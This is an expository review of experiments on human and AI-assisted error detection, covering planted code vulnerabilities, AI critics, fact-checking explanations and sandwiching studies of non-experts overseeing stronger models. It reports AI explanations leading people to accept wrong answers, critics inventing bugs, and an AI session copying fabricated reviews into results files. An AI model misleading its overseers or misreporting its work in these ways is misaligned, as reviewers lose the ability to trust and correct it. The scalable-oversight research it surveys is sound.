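Security holes in code are a natural test of whether reviewers can catch errors that take expertise to spot. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired reviewers to look for planted holes, including SQL injection, in a web application. Braz and colleagues describe the review as relatively ineffective. Edmundson's team concluded that finding a hole could take several reviewers, which might make manual review too expensive to be practical.

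In a 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 65% of the developers who reviewed code with a SQL injection vulnerability reported it before any warning. Another 66 developers reviewed nearly the same code with a less well-known vulnerability. The program, which managed employees' holidays, accepted a number without checking its range, so an employee could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative one. Only 14 of the 66 developers (21%) found this vulnerability.

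If a company picked reviewers at random from such a group and had them work separately, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers found the hole would be

1 − (1 − *C*)ⁿ,

where *C* is the catch rate of a single reviewer. With a catch rate of 65%, three reviewers would find the hole 96% of the time. With a catch rate of 21%, it would take ten reviewers to get above 90%. Colleagues who have had the same training and share the same habits would probably need even more, because they would tend to miss the same things.

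Both holes exist because the program accepts whatever the user types, and input checks would close either one. But SQL injection has a standard appearance that textbooks and even jokes have made familiar, and several developers said they recognised it at once. Reviewers had to imagine what a dishonest employee might enter to find the other hole.

The code also contained a bug unrelated to security, a special case that the program handled wrongly. Only 76 of the 146 developers found it, although developers routinely look for bugs of this type. Reviewers can therefore miss about half of the errors outside security too, even when they have the relevant expertise.

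After the researchers controlled for other factors, neither years as a professional developer nor years of using Java, the language of the code, predicted who would find the security hole. Developers who had reviewed code often in the past year did better, as did those who said they thought about security when writing code. Practice at this kind of checking seems to matter more than seniority, though with 146 participants and many factors in the analysis, the study could have missed a modest benefit of long experience.

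### Telling reviewers what to look for

After the first review, Braz and colleagues warned both groups that the code contained a vulnerability. Almost half of the developers who had missed the SQL injection vulnerability then found it, compared with about one in seven of those who had missed the unchecked number.

| Hole | Found unprompted | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
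| SQL injection (80 developers) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number (66 developers) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped mainly with the error that many developers already knew. It could not teach them to recognise an unfamiliar one.

A warning that an error definitely exists is also unrealistic, since nobody at work can give it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested an instruction any company could use. They gave 150 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, 160 lines of code for registering website users. The code had two planted security flaws. When a database command failed, the program copied the whole command into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now defeat.

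One group received no special instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security. The other two groups learned this too and also received a checklist. One group's checklist was general and had 22 questions, while the other's had 7 questions that all applied to this code. Both checklists covered the two security holes.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
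|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A single sentence about security raised the catch rate for the exposed password from almost nothing to nearly half. Across both vulnerabilities, the catch rate rose from 12% without instructions to 54% with them, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues say that the instructions made developers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure compares the odds (catches divided by misses).

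The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, even though the short one was almost a list of hints. Asking whether a program uses safe encryption helps only a reviewer who knows which methods are safe, and the developers' explanations support this reading. Those who missed MD5 despite the security instruction mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience, while those who missed the password in the log more often said they had overlooked it.

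Developers who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, but there was no clear link between time spent and finding MD5. This fits the prediction that extra time helps reviewers catch errors they can recognise but does little for errors they have never learned about. The evidence is only suggestive, because developers who took longer may also have differed in other ways.

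Before the experiment, the researchers asked two security engineers to review the code, and each found both holes before reading the checklist. Two people are too few to estimate a catch rate, and they knew the review was about security. But their success shows that the code contained enough information to find the holes, and that most of the developers who missed them lacked knowledge or attention.

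Neither coding experiment can show whether the extra catches came with more false alarms, because every participant received code with a security flaw and there were no clean versions on which to count them. Reviewers got credit only for identifying the actual flaw, so the rise in catches cannot be due to people simply voicing more suspicion. They may still have flagged more harmless code, and a team that adopts the security instruction might spend hours checking it.

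Telling reviewers to look for one kind of error can also distract them from other kinds. For example, developers told to concentrate on security instead of readability might find a security hole but miss a wrong calculation. Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment could not detect such a trade-off because they had removed every other defect they could find from the code.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

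Experimenters choose errors they can score, so the errors are not a random sample of those that occur in practice. Lim and colleagues needed exactly one error in each faulty chain of reasoning, in a step that a reader could point to. *EduPanel* changed 34 scores but kept only 26 for the analysis, dropping cases in which the experts had no clear consensus and cases that a viewer could not have judged from the video alone. In Braz and colleagues' experiments, the code on the screen was enough to reveal every vulnerability. These choices make the results easier to interpret, but they exclude hidden-information errors and the more obscure expertise errors, so the catch rates don't show how often reviewers would catch either kind.

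Detection and false-alarm rates measured on planted errors can transfer badly to real documents, which are less tidy. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges, not human reviewers, on notes with planted errors and on notes from three commercial products. The two judges that worked from a list of facts detected more omissions in the commercial notes but also raised far more false alarms. One judge's detection rate rose from 24.6% to 51.7%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%. The other's detection rate rose from 36.9% to 85.1%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 44.2%.

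The main reason is that a planted omission removes one fact from an otherwise complete note, whereas real notes leave out several things at once, which gives a judge more chances to notice something. Some of the apparent false alarms on commercial notes were also probably genuine omissions, in notes counted as correct because the researchers' earlier checks had missed them. An experiment on human reviewers would have the same problem if it used real notes without a complete list of their faults.

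Natural errors can be much easier to catch than planted ones. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often substitutes a similar-sounding word, which may leave a sentence that makes no sense. A language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly, so reviewers of AI-written notes can't count on the same success.

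The people in these experiments also differ from reviewers at work. Of the 522 who opened the website of the 2022 coding experiment, only 165 finished, and the researchers then excluded 15 for reasons such as leaving no comments. Those who remained were presumably more willing than most to read 160 lines of unfamiliar code, but they had never seen the rest of the program and had no colleague to ask. Their catch rates could therefore be higher or lower than in their own jobs. The researchers also wrote the code themselves, so the experiments don't show whether developers read more or less carefully when they know that an AI wrote the code.

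Errors were also unrealistically frequent in these experiments. Every program in the coding experiments had a security hole, and *EduPanel* altered more than a quarter of the scores its experts saw. A physician who signs dozens of sound drafts for every dangerous one has less reason to stay suspicious than these participants did.

Careful selection can leave out errors like one that occurred naturally in the *EduPanel* study. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of the division, but the cell copies its DNA before the division begins. Twelve experienced teachers watched the video and accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they did not know enough biology to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake.

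## Experiments in which an AI helps the reviewer

The AI system in *EduPanel* flagged a biology mistake that twelve experienced teachers had accepted. Such a flag is useful only if the reader can tell that it is right. Experiments with AI critics therefore need to measure how many more errors people find with help and how many false claims they accept.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran one of the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model criticised it for not mentioning that the setting was a video game.

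Paid workers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. When the model had written the summary, people working alone found a flaw in 54% of cases and people with help found one in 78%.

Most of the model's critiques identified something the summary had left out. Once the model has named a missing item, the reviewer no longer has to think of it, and only has to check whether it is in the text and whether it matters.

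A longer list of flaws could also mean that people were accepting bad suggestions. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked some workers to write misleading summaries with a hard-to-detect flaw and to record the flaw. Other workers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without AI help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones.

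The share of criticisms that were invalid stayed nearly constant, but the number of invalid ones rose because people with AI help wrote more criticisms overall. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

The task required no specialist knowledge. The workers had the source text and needed ten minutes at most. The critic mainly made up for their limited attention, and people still missed more than half of the intended flaws when they had its suggestions.

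### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic can only help with flaws that it describes, so Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could detect bad answers that it could not criticise. The model wrote two answers to the same question. The researchers chose between them once using the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and once using people's judgements of how serious the flaws it had criticised were.

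If using the estimates to pick answers works better than using the critiques, the estimates must contain information that the critiques leave out. The estimates worked better for summaries, and larger models did not narrow the gap. The critiques worked better for sums and reading-comprehension questions.

The gap does not prove that the model found flaws it failed to report. Saunders and colleagues point out that the estimate might rely on writing style, if workers who write in a certain way also tend to write worse summaries. Style would then help predict quality without giving a reviewer anything to check.

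### CriticGPT and bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the same idea to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that they trained in several steps:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written and edited subtle bugs into it. For each bug, they wrote the comment that a reviewer who had caught it would have made.
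2. They ran an existing critic on the altered code and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs harder to find.
3. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had found it.
4. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that this model would rate highly.
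5. For each new piece of code, a search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques and chose one by its predicted rating, with a bonus for commenting on more passages.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

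McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people made fewer comments. They think lack of knowledge, such as of a particular software library, mattered less, and the difficulty of the bugs mattered least. If they are right, the critic's thoroughness helped more than its expertise.

The researchers also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The natural set leaves out every bug that people had missed, which favours the human reviewers. CriticGPT has an advantage on the inserted bugs because they resemble those it trained on.

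In a third arrangement, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. On natural bugs, their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, but more than people working alone did.

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers could choose the balance between the two by adjusting the bonus for length. Teams of a person and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone at the same level of thoroughness.

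The critics helped much less in an experiment that measured people's accuracy directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked, without running either. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices, because the critic, an early version without the search procedure, could not find the bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also trained models to classify code as altered or unaltered. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. This is the reverse of what Saunders and colleagues found, where the estimates picked up on things that the critiques missed. A low score from a model is therefore weak evidence that a more detailed critique would find nothing.

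### What newer critics catch

CriticGPT is now an old system. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, from late 2024 and early 2025, on correct and flawed solutions in several fields. Experts had checked the solutions and recorded the errors in the flawed ones. The results below are for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that was among the best of those tested.

| Material | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Actual error identified |
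|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| Graduate-level science | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| Problems using theorems from mathematics, science and finance | 99% | 23% | 75% |
| Short Python programs | 98% | 3% | Not tested |

On the medical questions, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong, a clinician who could search the internet flagged 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the correct ones. The comparison shows that an AI critic can outperform a qualified reviewer, at least on difficult exam questions.

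In science, o3-mini caught nearly all the flawed solutions but also rejected almost half of the correct ones. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, had reviewed or rewritten those correct solutions, so most of those rejections were probably mistaken. If one solution in ten were wrong, a critic with these rates would flag about 50 of every 100 solutions, and the reviewer would still have to work out which 10 or so contained an error.

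The model also often flagged a flawed science solution without identifying the right error. Some of these mismatches are matters of opinion, since experts can disagree about which step goes wrong first. Even a model given the correct solution alongside the flawed one matched the experts' choice of first error only 74% of the time, so the 62% in the table is closer to the practical limit than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

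Models did worse than experts in one area, the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. Critics may be least reliable in obscure subjects like this, where human experts are also hard to find.

### Factual and contextual errors

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared how often a critic catches different types of error. Song planted one error of each of five types in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model then reviewed each piece in a new session, without the conversation that produced it.

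| Type of planted error | Caught in a new session |
|---|---|
| Factual mistake | 48% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% |
| Something important missing | 19% |
| Wording that readers could misunderstand | 19% |
| Unsuitable for its intended setting | 13% |

Factual mistakes and contradictions appear in the text, but to see that a program will not work in its intended environment, a critic needs to know about that environment, which the text may not describe. The low catch rate for such errors fits the theory that a critic cannot supply evidence it does not have. The rate could also be low because these planted errors were subtler, as Song did not match the error types for difficulty.

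The model reported about 4.5 problems per piece, and only about 1.4 of them matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had planted. A computer program did the matching, based on line numbers and shared words, so it could also have missed a correct finding that the model worded differently.

Asking for a second review in the original session did not help. Of the problems reported in the second review, 21% matched a planted error, compared with 26% for a single review. Reviewing in a new session worked better than reviewing twice in the original one, but not significantly better than reviewing once in the original one.

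An AI session copied the experiment's reviews into the results files without keeping the original output. Song later found that 92% of the descriptions in one set of reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Nobody could confirm that these reviews were genuine, so Song withdrew the set. Without it, two of the first version's main findings were no longer statistically significant.

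### Counterexamples in mathematics papers

By the autumn of 2026, AI critics were finding errors in the work of professional mathematicians. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes one such study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, and to look for a counterexample to each. After a verification step, they sorted the results by severity.

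| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Meaning clear, but wording allows an exception | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The model found at least one counterexample in nearly two thirds of the earlier papers, although most of the errors were easy to repair. We can't calculate catch rates from these figures, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contained. The search would also miss a faulty proof of a true theorem, since a true theorem has no counterexample.

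Gehrunger thinks the later papers had fewer errors because authors had begun to check their drafts with AI and fix what it found. Another possibility is that more of the later papers contained AI-written arguments, in which a model may have more trouble finding errors. The drop in the most serious category is also uncertain because it is based on only two of the 137 later papers.

A counterexample proves that a theorem is false, and a less expert reviewer can often check it with a calculation, without trusting the model.

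### Explanations and evidence

Many critics instead give a verdict and an explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well these verdicts and explanations help people without specialist knowledge. Eighty online workers judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a collection written to fool readers.

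People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time. Those who also saw ten passages from Wikipedia were right 73% of the time, and those who saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation were right 74% of the time. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages.

The average hides a large difference between cases in which ChatGPT was right and cases in which it was wrong. Because each claim was either true or false, anyone who judged it correctly when ChatGPT was wrong had in effect caught ChatGPT's error. The same results therefore give catch rates and false-alarm rates for ChatGPT's verdicts:

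| What people saw | Catch rate (ChatGPT wrong) | False-alarm rate (ChatGPT right) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 49% | 39% | 0.3 |
| Claim and passages | 54% | 21% | 0.9 |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.7 |

Reading the explanation made people more willing to agree with ChatGPT, whether or not it was right. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen only the claim. Some said they trusted the explanation because they knew nothing about the subject. Others found it convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

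Explanations still gave the highest overall accuracy because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. If the rates in the table stayed the same, passages would give higher accuracy when ChatGPT was right less than about 70% of the time. But the first column matters most for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors, and explanations did worst there.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies. The first showed people an argument for the claim next to an argument against it, much like a very short debate. The second showed them the passages together with the explanation. Both made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but neither gave significantly better results than the passages alone.

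Later experiments had partly similar results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI's answers against a document. With explanations, people relied on the AI more and detected fewer of its errors. Relevant passages from the document reduced their reliance, sometimes so much that they tended to reject correct answers.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) found no such harm from explanations. Its participants could click to reveal two passages of evidence, whether or not they also saw an explanation. According to a summary of the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants often used this evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Explanations may therefore be less dangerous when reviewers can easily open evidence to check them.

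### Help without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the parts of an AI's help more thoroughly. At Google DeepMind, they built a fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and defined its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

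The AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and was right about 87.7% of them. Online workers, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time.

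The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Overall accuracy rose significantly only when workers saw the search results and selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict. When the fact-checker was right, this evidence raised the workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the fact-checker was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

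Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the fact-checker was right, at 84% to 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers without help. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference in either case. Neither did a pair of opposing arguments, perhaps because the arguments were so long that people ignored them.

Selecting quotations helped because it spared workers the slow part of the job and left the judgement to them. Also, if the fact-checker retrieves the right page but gives the wrong verdict, its quotations can still be accurate, and a worker who sees only those can reach the right answer.

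Jain and colleagues got the highest accuracy, 91.3%, by accepting the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using a majority vote of workers with evidence for the rest. Accuracy was 89.3% when the workers had no help and 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

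Workers also improved with practice. In a later round, those without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer significantly helped workers on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. AI help that is useful to beginners can mislead people once they are better at the task than the AI.

### Judging the critic

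The main objection to using AI critics is that a reviewer who cannot judge the work may not be able to judge a critique of it either. Whether this is true depends on what the critique contains.

McAleese and colleagues reproduce a critique of a program that should open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The program checks whether the file's address begins with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. The critique turned an expertise error into something close to a surface error, because a manager who has never written code can see that "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir", and a programmer can confirm the flaw by testing it.

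In another example, CriticGPT criticized a short encryption program for using the wrong name for a software library, which risked confusion with an older, insecure one, and for skipping a check that would reveal tampering with the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this program is false, but they do not say which. Both criticisms sound plausible, and a lay reader could not tell whether either is true without looking it up or asking someone.

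Reviewers can sometimes spot a false critique without expert knowledge. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT replied that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicts the claim. A reviewer who knows nothing about Neptune can reject that, because 14 is more than 13. But workers in the same experiment followed ChatGPT's wrong explanations 65% of the time, so most of its mistakes were either less obvious or went unread.

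Even experts find it hard to judge an argument that reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments of this kind about Python programs and asked programmers to say what was wrong with them. The programmers' answers matched those of other experts only 26% of the time. Some of this mismatch is disagreement about which flaw matters. Still, a reviewer who accepts such a critique will be right to reject the program but may then try to fix the wrong thing.

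How far a lay reader can check a critique depends on the evidence that comes with it:

| What the critique provides | What a lay reader can do |
|---|---|
| Two statements in the output that conflict | Compare them |
| A passage from the source that a summary left out | Find the passage and decide whether it matters |
| An input that makes a program fail | Run the program, if the correct result is clear |
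| A quotation from an outside source | Open the source and check the wording and context |
| A claim about good practice in a specialist field | Very little, without a trusted reference or an expert |

The objection is therefore strongest for professional judgements, such as whether a treatment suits a patient or an encryption method is strong enough. In these cases, a lay reviewer can use a critic's flags to decide which parts an expert should check, which saves time if there are not too many false alarms.

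For hidden-information errors, the critic needs evidence from outside the output, such as the coding agent's log. If the critic quotes every command the agent ran, the shop manager can see that none of them was a test.

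## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts overseeing a stronger model

Reviewers who work from a critic's list see only the flaws the critic describes. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts can question the model themselves. This directly tests whether people can use a model's help to catch its own errors when those errors would normally take expertise to spot.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. By then, language models had learned from a lot of medical research and a lot of outdated and mistaken advice. Cotra asked how people with no medical training could get the good advice from such a model without the bad.

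Sandwiching is named for the model's position between two groups of people, because it must be more capable at the task than the non-experts and less reliable than the experts. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that its results are sound. They may use any technique, such as asking the same question in many ways and accepting only advice that stays the same, but they may not use anything from the experts, including textbooks. At the end, the experts grade the results. If the results fall short, the researchers change the technique and start again.

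Sandwiching experiments need tasks on which experts know the answer. If the non-experts graded their own work, they would count an answer that merely looked good to them as a success. Researchers hope to find a technique so dependable that the experts have nothing left to correct, and then to use it on work that no expert can grade. But a technique could work on every task with an answer key and still fail on harder ones.

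### Exam questions and short stories

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues described the first attempt at sandwiching, which took place at the AI company Anthropic. They simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys, so no expert had to take part. The participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it.

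Some participants answered questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from school, university and professional practice exams, and often lacked the knowledge they needed. Others answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. Anyone who reads English well could answer these after spending 15 to 30 minutes on the story, but participants had five minutes. The full story was included in the model's conversation, and participants could scroll through it too.

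The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. They could not search the web, and they saw the correct answer after answering each question.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
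| Model, with the best prompting method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result and 18 to 28 points higher than people working alone. The test's makers estimated the expert figure for MMLU rather than measuring it.

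The table has four voters because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, far above the others and above the model, so they were too skilled to serve as the non-experts the design requires. Excluding them was reasonable, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

On MMLU, participants learned to ask for individual facts and definitions before asking for an answer. They also asked the model separately whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions, to see whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY, one participant's most reliable method was to ask the model to quote the part of the story that contained the answer. This made the answer easier to check, because a reader can find a quotation in the text within seconds.

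Help from the model also made people too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The group vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they had no way to check them.

These results imply a minimum number of errors that people corrected. If the model did as well on the participants' MMLU questions as on the whole set, it got about 43 in 100 wrong when asked directly. To score 18 points higher, people must have correctly answered at least 18 of those 43. It is unclear from these figures how they did this, though they may have cross-examined the model or already known the answers.

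### Answer what you know and defer on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked for an explanation in the transcripts of Bowman's experiment. Longer conversations ended in correct answers less often, whereas we might expect the opposite if careful questioning had produced the gains on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best on questions they didn't ask the model about. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

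Recchia and colleagues, some of whom also made *FindTheFlaws*, suggest that participants often followed a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference. The rule would have been little use there, since participants would not already know what happens in an unfamiliar short story.

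Hard questions lead to longer conversations and to more wrong answers, so the pattern in the transcripts could appear even if every extra message helped. But a rough calculation suggests that the rule could account for most of the gain. If people guess among the four options when they don't know an answer, then to score 57% alone they must know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the remaining 57% correctly. If they replace their guesses with the model's answers, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too, they will score 43 + 33 = 76%, close to the 75.4% that Bowman's participants scored.

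The close match is partly luck. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people also found hard, and people often misjudge what they know. Both would lower the rule's score, so more of the gain would have to come from real questioning. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 76.8% that participants achieved, which fits the idea that checkable quotations helped.

The rule raises accuracy only while the reviewer knows things that the model does not. If *k* is the share of questions that the reviewer can answer, and *m* is the model's accuracy on those questions, then following the rule adds

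*k* × (1 − *m*)

to the model's own accuracy. On all the other questions, the reviewer simply repeats the model's answer, right or wrong. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and works with three successive models:

| Model | Right on the 40 the reviewer knows | Right on the other 60 | Model alone | Reviewer with model | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 24 | 36 | 60 | 76 | 16 of 40 |
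| Improved | 36 | 48 | 84 | 88 | 4 of 16 |
| Knows everything the reviewer knows | 40 | 54 | 94 | 94 | 0 of 6 |

The combined score rises with each model, from 76 to 88 to 94, while the catch rate falls from 40% to 25% to zero. An experiment that measured only combined accuracy would therefore show steady improvement even as the reviewer stopped catching errors. All six errors left with the third model are on questions the reviewer cannot answer, and these are the expertise errors that oversight is supposed to catch.

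Real reviewers would do somewhat worse, because they sometimes feel sure of a wrong answer. They would often be right to overrule an early model, but wrong every time they disagreed with the last model in the table.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that each of its eight datasets had some questions that people answered correctly and both of the models it tested got wrong.

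People can also improve on the rule by being more selective about when to defer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions, then could change their answers after seeing the answers, explanations and confidence scores of several AI systems. Teams were right 92.4% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge, every time when they went along with an answer on which the AI systems agreed, and only 52.3% of the time when they relied on the systems' confidence scores. Agreement is a useful signal because reviewers can see it without knowing anything about the subject, but it doesn't help them catch mistakes that the systems share.

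### Questions on which people know almost nothing

If the gains come from people's own knowledge, they should disappear when people know very little about the subject. Recchia and colleagues tested this in an experiment that they treat as preliminary in their 2026 paper and describe in full in the longer preprint, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Every question had two possible answers. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model and then gave a final answer, all without using the web. The researchers told them which techniques had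 seemed to work for Bowman's participants, and that the model was usually but not always right.

Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model before they began, one for each answer.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Participants, before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants, after talking to the model | 69% |
| Participants, after reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
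| Model, asked directly | 75% |

People's first answers were only slightly better than tossing a coin. Talking to the model improved them, but people without the arguments still did significantly worse than if they had accepted all the model's answers. The difference in accuracy between the group with the arguments and the model could be due to chance.

The average again combines questions the model got wrong with questions it got right. Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong, which gave 192 chances to catch an error. Participants answered 72 of these correctly, a catch rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected the model's correct answers about 18% of the time. Because the model's correct answers were three times as common as its wrong ones, there were around 100 false alarms, compared with 72 catches.

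Even the figure of 72 overstates how many errors people detected. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time, so there was no error to catch. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful from the model, entered the opposite of the intended answer, already knew the answer or broke the rules by looking it up. In the remaining 40, the participant led the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Participants therefore corrected about 21% of the model's original errors through skilful questioning.

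An exploratory analysis in the preprint found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer whether or not it was right, so the arguments may have worked by making people more sceptical of everything the model told them. Si and colleagues found something similar when they showed people opposing explanations. The 2026 paper gives only the overall accuracy for each group. The researchers had not planned to test this result, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

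### How far searching can replace expertise

None of the participants so far had access to outside sources, but a reviewer at work usually does.

GPQA, a set of 448 questions published by Rein and colleagues in 2023, tests how well a capable person can answer specialist questions by searching the web. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, to be "Google-proof". Other specialists in the same field and highly skilled people from outside it then answered them. The outsiders could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

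According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists were right 65% of the time, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they identified in retrospect. The outsiders were right 34% of the time. Guessing alone would give 25%, so someone who guessed whenever they didn't know the answer would need to know about 12% of the answers to match the outsiders' score and about 53% to match the specialists' 65%.

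These figures suggest that a clever generalist with a search engine can't be relied on to replace a specialist, but they describe an extreme case. The question writers set out to make the answers hard to find by searching, and most specialist questions aren't written that way. The outsiders also had to find the answers themselves, whereas a reviewer sees a proposed answer with reasons. Those reasons may make the answer easier to check, or may simply persuade the reviewer to accept it.

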